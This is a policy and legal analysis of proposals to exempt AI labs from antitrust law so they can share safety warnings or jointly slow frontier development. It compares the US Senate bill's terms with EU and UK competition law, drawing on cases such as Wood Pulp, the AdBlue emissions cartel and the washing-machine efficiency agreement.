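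The idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies' safety talks has divided Republicans in Congress. Two Republican senators spoke out about it on 15 September, and the headline of Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, conveys their reaction with the phrase "Are you freaking nuts". But Banks is also a Republican, as are six of the nine House members whom Schiff's office named as backers of the bill.

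Some people close to the White House also object to regulation. In August David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that it would cause long waits for approval and handicap the US in competition with China (Fortune, 2026).

Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had already praised the rivalry that a slowdown would reduce. In March he urged antitrust enforcers to leave the industry alone, arguing that it was competitive. He said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and to see them overtake one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

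If the government neither grants an exemption nor creates a regulator, a lab that wants to slow down can only do so alone, unless the president uses section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

The bill could prevent state attorneys general from challenging an exempt slowdown on behalf of their residents. Its definition of antitrust law comes from the 2015 cyber-sharing Act and includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

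### Guidance without an exemption

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines would be a quicker way to help the labs than a statutory exemption because they need no vote in Congress. As of early December the agencies do not appear to have published a draft.

The effect of any new guidance would depend heavily on its details. Guidance written on Andreessen Horowitz's proposed terms might not cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agencies could more easily fill the gaps that the Competitive Enterprise Institute found in the 2014 statement on cyber threats by adding jailbreaks and poisoned training data to its examples.

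Most of the specialists on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel preferred guidance to an exemption. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. Another wanted prompt answers to requests for business review letters, and thought these would reassure companies and set limits. Several distrusted Congress. One of them wrote that a "one-size statutory exemption" was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition, but also lacked confidence in today's agencies.

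The panel is useful for its arguments but is not a survey. The Chamber did not report how many people responded. It also asked respondents to choose between "no exemption" and "an exemption or guidance", so neither option suited people who wanted guidance but opposed an exemption. At least one respondent was willing to accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

Unlike a statute, guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing. It also cannot change the underlying law, so the agencies can explain how labs may share warnings but cannot legalize a naked agreement to stop training.

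### Leaving the law alone, or regulating directly

The argument for leaving the law unchanged is that genuine safety work mostly passes the existing tests. One of the Chamber's specialists saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggested a standards organisation instead. Companies that want exemptions also tend to ask for more protection than they need, and the public cannot easily tell which parts are necessary.

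Amodei's description of a "race to the top" partly supports this view. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If competition for staff and customers spreads good habits, a law that protects competition also protects safety. But Amodei thinks the race to the bottom is real too. Recruits and customers can only reward precautions they know about, and they may care too little about dangers to other people.

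Direct regulation would avoid the need for an agreement between competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Hanley is known for his work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, although he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. One of the Chamber's specialists similarly argued that the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety.

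A law would bind every lab, including any that refused to join a voluntary pause, and elected officials would decide how much progress to give up for safety. With an exemption, the labs would choose which dangers justify a delay and how long it lasts. Regulation has the drawbacks Sacks describes, and the leading labs might end up writing the rules. Passing a law would also take time, and Congress may not pass mandatory rules even though OpenAI has asked for them.

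An exemption for security warnings seems worth having whether or not Congress regulates AI. It would do little harm to customers and would protect labs from private suits, which agency guidance cannot do. An exemption for slowdowns is harder to justify because it would let labs limit competition that benefits customers. If Congress will not regulate, a slowdown exemption could still be better than nothing, provided someone other than the labs had to approve each agreement.

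### Choices in designing an exemption

The U.S. Senate bill leaves several safeguards out. The table compares its terms with what a stricter version could do.

| Choice | The Senate bill | What stricter terms would prevent | What they would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered subjects | Listed security risks, for both warnings and slowdowns | Labs calling ordinary limits on competition a safety measure | A new danger might fall outside the list |
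| Government presence | Written notice of a slowdown; no official has to attend or approve | Safety talks drifting into prices and release dates | Delay, and more political influence over the labs |
| Disclosure | The notices stay secret | Slowdowns that customers never hear about | Attackers might learn of an unfixed flaw |
| Access for smaller firms | No requirement | The largest labs keeping useful warnings to themselves | More leaks and slower discussions |
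| Expiry | None | An exemption outliving the need for it | Uncertainty as the end date approaches |
| Private suits | A complete defence if the labs can prove their purpose | Labs ignoring their customers' losses | Cautious labs might not cooperate |

Requiring an official's approval would make the biggest difference to slowdowns. Section 708 requires such approval, but under the Senate bill labs could begin a slowdown as soon as they had sent the notice. The attorney general could then ask a court to stop it. Even if the labs' motives were good, the attorney general could win by showing that the slowdown was reasonably likely to increase the overall security risk. A pause might do so, for example, if it let a Chinese lab take the lead with a less carefully tested model.

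The House Rules Committee text from June gave officials much more power. The labs would have lost their protection if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An administration could have used this power to punish a lab it disliked, which is a realistic concern after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Requiring approval in advance carries a similar danger, but the labs would know whether they were protected before they began.

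Secrecy is easier to justify for warnings than for slowdowns. A warning might describe exactly how a model helps someone attack a power grid, and that shouldn't be published until the labs have fixed the problem. But if a slowdown is secret, customers might buy a year's subscription without knowing that the labs had agreed to hold back the next model. Congress could require the labs to publish who had agreed to wait and for how long, while keeping the technical details confidential.

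Smaller firms need access to warnings because their models may have the same flaws. The easiest rule would be to let any developer join the warning system if it could keep the information secure. A start-up that cannot build frontier models has nothing to pause, so it would benefit less from joining a slowdown than from seeing the terms and being able to object if the leading developers' plan cut it off from a model it relied on.

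An end date would force Congress to check whether the exemption was working. The 2015 cyber-sharing Act has lapsed repeatedly, which is a good reason not to make the term too short. An agreement under section 708 can last up to five years before renewal, and a term of that length would at least be longer than most research plans in the industry.

Private suits pose the hardest choice, because the threat of triple damages deters useful cooperation as well as cartels. The research Act of 1993 offers a compromise, under which customers can recover only their actual loss. Take the earlier example of a slowdown that costs subscribers $120 million, and assume that without any protection they would certainly win. The labs then expect to pay, before interest and legal costs:

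- with no protection, 3 × $120 million = $360 million;
- with damages limited to the actual loss, $120 million;
- with a complete defence that they have a 70% chance of proving, 30% × $360 million = $108 million.

On these assumptions, the limit on damages is worth almost as much to the labs as the defence is, and the subscribers are sure of compensation. But the limit would not make the slowdown legal, so a court could still order the labs to end it. If Congress combined the limit with the defence, the labs' expected cost would fall to 30% × $120 million = $36 million, and the subscribers would still recover their whole loss if the labs failed to prove that safety was their purpose.

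## European and UK competition law

A US exemption would protect labs only from American law. The EU and the UK apply their own rules to agreements that affect their customers, even if the companies made those agreements elsewhere, and frontier labs sell the same models there as in the US. A lab could delay a release only in the US, but slowing a training run would also affect customers in the EU and the UK.

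The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, faced a similar issue in *Wood Pulp* (1988). The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had fined producers from several countries for coordinating the prices of pulp they sold in Europe. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that a 1918 US law exempted from antitrust. The Court held that EU law applied because the producers had carried out the alleged agreement in Europe. It saw no conflict with the 1918 law because that law allowed export cartels but did not require them. The Court would probably reach the same conclusion about a lab that relied on an exemption from Congress.

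### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. The article's examples of prohibited conduct include limiting "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes what a coordinated slowdown of AI would do. The Sherman Act has no such list of examples.

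An agreement can restrict competition "by object" or "by effect". If experience and economic context show that a type of agreement is harmful enough, a competition authority does not have to prove any effects. Otherwise, it must compare the market with how it would have been without the agreement.

An agreement can be a restriction by object even if it has a good purpose. Ireland had more beef-processing capacity than it needed, and in 2002 the main processors planned to rescue the struggling industry by cutting capacity by about a quarter. The companies that stayed would pay the others to close. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the plan restricted competition by object. If AI labs agreed to pause training, they would also be taking capacity out of use, so they should expect the same classification.

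Restrictions by object resemble the American per se rule, with one important difference. Companies can still defend any agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

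The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the limit based on that year would be about $35 billion. Actual fines are usually far lower because the Commission starts from the sales the agreement affected. The Commission cannot send anyone to prison. Customers can sue in national courts for their actual loss plus interest, but EU law does not triple the damages.

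The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains almost the same prohibition, the same four conditions and the same 10% limit. British courts generally follow EU judgments from before 2021 but are not bound by later ones. In the UK, individuals who agree to limit supply or production can also commit a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence does not apply if the parties publish the details in the required way before they start, so the risk is mainly to people who arrange a slowdown in secret.

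### Private contact and public signals

In June 2001 the five companies that ran the Dutch mobile networks met and discussed cutting the commission they paid to phone dealers. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. If rivals exchange information about their plans and stay in the market, an authority may presume that each of them used it. The same presumption applies to a company that only listened, unless it publicly distances itself from the discussion or reports it.

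This presumption would make the weeks of joint work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind much riskier legally in Europe. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* have to show that the labs made some commitment, while the Commission might need to show only that one lab told the others when it planned to start its next training run.

EU law is also stricter than US law on information exchanges that are not part of a wider cartel. American courts require the plaintiff in such a case to show harm to competition. Portugal's competition authority fined fourteen banks €225 million in 2019 for sharing their current and planned loan terms and monthly lending volumes over more than ten years. It did not show that borrowers had paid more. In *Banco BPN* (2024) the Court of Justice accepted that such an exchange can be a restriction by object, which is a breach that requires no proof of harmful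 effects, particularly if it reveals a competitor's plans to change its terms. The banks escaped the fines in 2025, when a Lisbon appeals court ruled that the time limit had run out.

European authorities have been less successful against public announcements. When the pulp producers' case returned to the Court of Justice in 1993, the Court overturned most of the Commission's findings. The producers had announced their prices to customers every quarter, and the trade press had quickly reported them. The Court held that these announcements did not in themselves reduce a producer's uncertainty about what its rivals would do. It also held that parallel prices proved coordination only if there was no other plausible explanation.

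The Commission tried again with container shipping lines, which regularly announced price increases several weeks ahead, usually giving only the increase per container, not the full price. Customers could not tell what they would pay, and the lines could change their minds, so the Commission suspected the announcements mainly helped the lines test one another's intentions.

Fourteen container shipping lines offered commitments, which the European Commission made binding in July 2016 without deciding whether they had broken the law. For three years, the lines had to publish prices that included at least the main charges, could not announce them more than 31 days before they took effect, and had to treat them as maximum prices.

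Dario Amodei's essay on pacing looks fairly safe by this standard, because it gave rivals no date or limit to copy. If a lab announced that it would delay its next model until March, but would drop the delay if no other lab did the same, the Commission could object as it did to the shipping lines.

### The exhaust-cleaning cartel

The European case closest to an AI slowdown concerned diesel cars. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, whose group includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike.

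Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills, and an estimate of average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged sensitive information on these points. Each could then be fairly confident that the others would not advertise a car that cleaned its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission found that they had the technology to do better and had agreed not to compete on using it.

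The Commission announced its decision in July 2021:

| Company | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About €502 million | Reduced because it cooperated |
| BMW | About €373 million | No reduction for revealing evidence |
| Daimler | None | It reported the cartel and avoided about €727 million |

All three companies admitted their part and settled. The Commission also cut the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel that restricted technical development without fixing prices or sharing markets. Labs could hardly expect the same discount now that there is a precedent.

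Engineers at competing carmakers may lawfully work together, and the Commission told these companies which parts of their cooperation raised no concern. They could standardise the tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. These measures helped the system work and left each company free to clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The agreement on tank sizes and ranges removed that freedom in practice, although the engineers may have seen it as another technical specification. The American carmakers in the 1969 smog case had allegedly also used technical cooperation to limit each other's freedom to reduce pollution.

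If labs agree on the format of a biological weapons test, their agreement resembles carmakers' standardisation of the filler neck for AdBlue, an emissions-cleaning fluid, which the European Commission said raised no competition concerns in its 2021 car emissions case. An agreement that nobody will test for more than two weeks limits how safe any of their models can be. If labs agree to slow development because it is dangerous, the Commission would still call this a limit on technical development and expect them to prove that the agreement meets the four conditions for exemption under Article 101(3) TFEU.

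Labs that secretly agreed to slow development would also risk being reported by one another. Each would know that the first to report the agreement could receive immunity, as Daimler did, and avoid a fine that might run into billions.

### Detergents and scrapped cars

Two other cartels formed around environmental work. In the early 2000s, Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever took part in a trade association programme to make washing powder more concentrated, so that customers would use less powder and packaging. While carrying it out, they agreed not to lower prices when the packs became smaller. They also limited special offers and later discussed direct price increases. The cartel covered eight countries and lasted about three years.

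In April 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million. Henkel paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. Nobody objected to the companies' switch to concentrated laundry powder, but the programme did not require them to agree on prices. Labs that jointly adopt expensive safety tests could be similarly tempted to agree on how much of the cost to pass on to subscribers.

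In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed fines of about £78 million in a parallel case. Among other things, companies had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled beyond the legal minimum. AI labs would be making a similar mistake if they agreed not to advertise their safety records, perhaps to avoid frightening customers.

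### Can the public interest excuse a restriction?

European courts have sometimes accepted public-interest reasons for limiting competition that US courts would exclude under *Professional Engineers*. The Dutch bar banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice found that the ban limited competition but did not break EU law, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent. The Court later took the same approach to anti-doping rules in sport.

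In *European Superleague* (2023) the Court limited the use of *Wouters*. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required their permission for new competitions and threatened to punish clubs and players who joined an unapproved one. The Court held that *Wouters* cannot excuse a restriction by object, which leaves Article 101(3) as the only defence. Labs also have no public role like that of a bar association or a sports federation. *Wouters* might help an AI testing body defend its confidentiality rules, but it is very unlikely to justify a pause.

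Article 101(3) is more promising. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement under which washing machine makers with more than 95% of European sales would stop making their least efficient machines. Some buyers would lose the cheapest models, but the Commission calculated that they would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

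The Dutch authority reached the opposite conclusion in 2013 about a plan to close five old coal power stations. It estimated that higher electricity prices would cost customers about €75 million a year, while cleaner air would be worth about €30 million. It gave no credit for lower carbon emissions, because the EU caps total emissions and other companies could have used the permits that the power stations no longer needed.

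A slowdown among a few labs could face the same objection, since other developers might use the time to catch up. The labs would have to show that their pause reduced the total danger rather than just moving it to another company.

Economic theory gives them some support on the first condition. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model how companies decide when to deploy a risky AI system. They find that competition can make companies deploy too early when being first brings an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But some companies in the model wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. An authority would want evidence of which problem the labs have.

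The second condition may be easier to meet for agreements between AI developers than for many environmental agreements. The Commission counts benefits to society if the customers harmed by an agreement overlap substantially with the people who benefit. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and they would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe along with everyone else.

Indispensability is the hardest condition for a general pause to meet. The Commission would ask why each lab could not run the tests and decide for itself, or why a law could not achieve the same result. An agreement to do what EU law already requires is generally not indispensable.

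The fourth condition leaves some room for a temporary limit. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors allow even an industry-wide agreement if the companies still compete strongly on at least one important aspect, such as price. Labs that held back one dangerous capability for three months could satisfy this, but it would be much harder for labs that stopped all improvement.

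### Sustainability standards

The 2023 guidelines also contain a "soft" safe harbour for sustainability standards, under which a standard that meets six conditions is unlikely to break Article 101. The guidelines define sustainability broadly to include social development and human rights, and refer to the ability of future generations to meet their needs. A lab could reasonably argue that this definition covers preventing an AI catastrophe, although the Commission was plainly thinking of matters such as pollution and working conditions.

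Suppose the leading labs agreed not to release any model that failed a shared test for dangerous capabilities, and the Commission accepted this as a sustainability standard.

| Condition | Could the labs meet it? |
|---|---|
| Open and transparent process | Yes, if start-ups and European developers can take part |
| No obligation on companies that stay outside | Yes |
| Freedom to apply a higher standard | Yes, if each lab may add stricter tests |
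| No unnecessary exchange of sensitive information | Probably, with an independent tester |
| Fair access to the standard | Yes, though some test questions must stay secret |
| No significant rise in price or loss of quality, *or* a combined market share of at most 20% | Doubtful |

The leading labs would have trouble meeting the last condition of the safe harbour. Together they have far more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that the standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Customers who never get a more capable model could call that a loss of quality. If the safe harbour did not apply, the labs could still rely on Article 101(3).

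The European Commission's guidelines have long treated ordinary technical standards leniently if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, everyone has fair access and nobody has to comply. A voluntary AI test could qualify even if it had nothing to do with sustainability. Constantin is therefore not quite right that the soft safe harbour for sustainability standards is the only one the Commission has created for standards between competitors. The sustainability route matters because it allows participants to bind themselves, which labs worried about a race would want.

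EU law also exempts many joint research agreements between competitors, but generally only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. As in the United States, this exemption would not cover a promise to produce less.

The CMA's 2023 Green Agreements Guidance lets companies making climate change agreements count the benefits to everyone in the UK, not only to their own customers. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so it does not apply to agreements to protect against hackers, biological weapons or loss of control, however serious the danger.

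Under the UK's Competition Act, a minister can exclude agreements from the prohibition on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", and can do so retroactively. The government used this power in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. A minister could exclude an agreement to pause AI training much faster than Congress could pass an exemption, but the order would protect the labs only from UK competition law.

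### Lobbying officials and obeying them

Europe has no equivalent of the US Noerr-Pennington doctrine, but companies may generally lobby for a law together. If a legislature adopts the limit they want, the restriction comes from the state. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of expression and association. Protection for joint lobbying is less well defined than in the United States, and in neither place does it cover side agreements between the companies.

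Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to mislead a regulator. Roche sold a cancer drug, Avastin, that many doctors used as a cheap treatment for an eye disease. Novartis sold Lucentis, a much more expensive drug approved for that disease, and Roche earned royalties on it. In 2014 the Italian competition authority fined the two companies about €180 million for arranging to exaggerate the dangers of using Avastin in the eye. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that an agreement to give regulators, doctors and the public misleading safety information could be a restriction by object. Labs that jointly warn the EU about the dangers of open-weight models should therefore be able to support every claim.

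A minister's encouragement offers little protection under European competition law, just as official approval offered little to the American oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. In 2001 the price of French beef collapsed after an outbreak of mad cow disease, and farmers blockaded slaughterhouses. That October, under pressure from the agriculture minister, four farmers' federations and two slaughterers' federations agreed to set minimum prices and temporarily stop imports. The Commission warned them in November that the agreement looked illegal. They let the written agreement expire but secretly continued it orally.

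The Commission fined the federations €16.7 million in 2003. It had already reduced the fines substantially because of the crisis, and had reduced the slaughterers' fines further because of the minister's pressure and the blockades. In 2006 an EU court cut most of the fines by another quarter, but held that a government's knowledge, approval or encouragement does not make an agreement lawful. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2008. As in the United States, a company has a defence only if the law left it no choice.

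### How companies get advance approval

Until 2004, companies could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption, as the washing machine makers did. The EU then abolished this system, partly because the Commission could not keep up with the notifications. Companies now assess their own agreements, usually with costly legal advice, and find out whether their assessment was right if someone challenges the agreement.

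The Commission can still write an informal guidance letter on a new or unresolved question. In April 2020 it took a similar step for makers of generic medicines that wanted to coordinate production for Covid patients. In July 2025 it issued letters on a plan by port operators to move to electric equipment and a plan by car companies to negotiate patent licences together. A letter does not bind national authorities or courts, and the Commission can change its mind if the facts change.

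Some national authorities are more willing to advise companies. Under its "open-door policy", the CMA gives informal advice on environmental agreements and does not expect to fine companies that discussed a plan with it, disclosed the relevant facts and dealt with its concerns. In France, companies can seek help in checking whether a sustainability project fits the competition rules, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's speech *2026 National Fair Competition Conference of China* (2026).

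None of these services was designed for AI safety, and Constantin reported in September that nobody had asked Brussels for a waiver. A joint testing programme would suit a guidance letter well, because the legal question is new and the labs could describe the whole plan before they started. For a joint pause, the labs would probably need a law or, in the UK, a ministerial order.

### What European officials have said about pacing

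European officials have supported the aim of pacing without explaining how it would fit competition law. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU favoured innovation but that companies must prove their services are safe (Reuters, *EU demands AI companies prove safety compliance*, 2026).

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went further in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September. She said that heads of leading companies had told her it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models" (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, 2026). She promised to invite the main frontier labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

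The invitation is awkward for the Commission because von der Leyen and her fellow commissioners also decide its cartel cases, and it would be embarrassing for them to fine the labs for an agreement reached at such a meeting. National authorities and customers would have less reason to hold back, and the French beef case suggests that von der Leyen's support would not be a defence. The labs would be safest using the meeting to tell officials what rules they want.

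Her speech also drew criticism from Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale", Soares and Jahangir report. Two days later Mistral (Europe's leading AI company) and others accused their US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance, according to *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Mistral has an obvious interest in keeping the race open, but its ability to complain to the Commission makes a European investigation more likely if the labs formalise a slowdown.

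The EU's antitrust chief seems less open to coordination than von der Leyen. According to the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the chief believes that rivalry makes AI safer, which is the opposite of Amodei's view. Neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have published a view on whether labs may lawfully agree to slow down.

The EU's AI Act has made some agreements between labs unnecessary. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei proposed had been law in Europe since August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Each lab owes these duties to public authorities, so it does not need a promise from its rivals. But the Act does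 not limit the pace of development.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, each signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept and does not release a model that exceeds that limit. The signatories make these commitments to the EU's AI Office, not to one another, which keeps the antitrust risk low. The antitrust risk would rise if they privately agreed on the same limit, or if one lab told another that its next model was about to exceed its limit.
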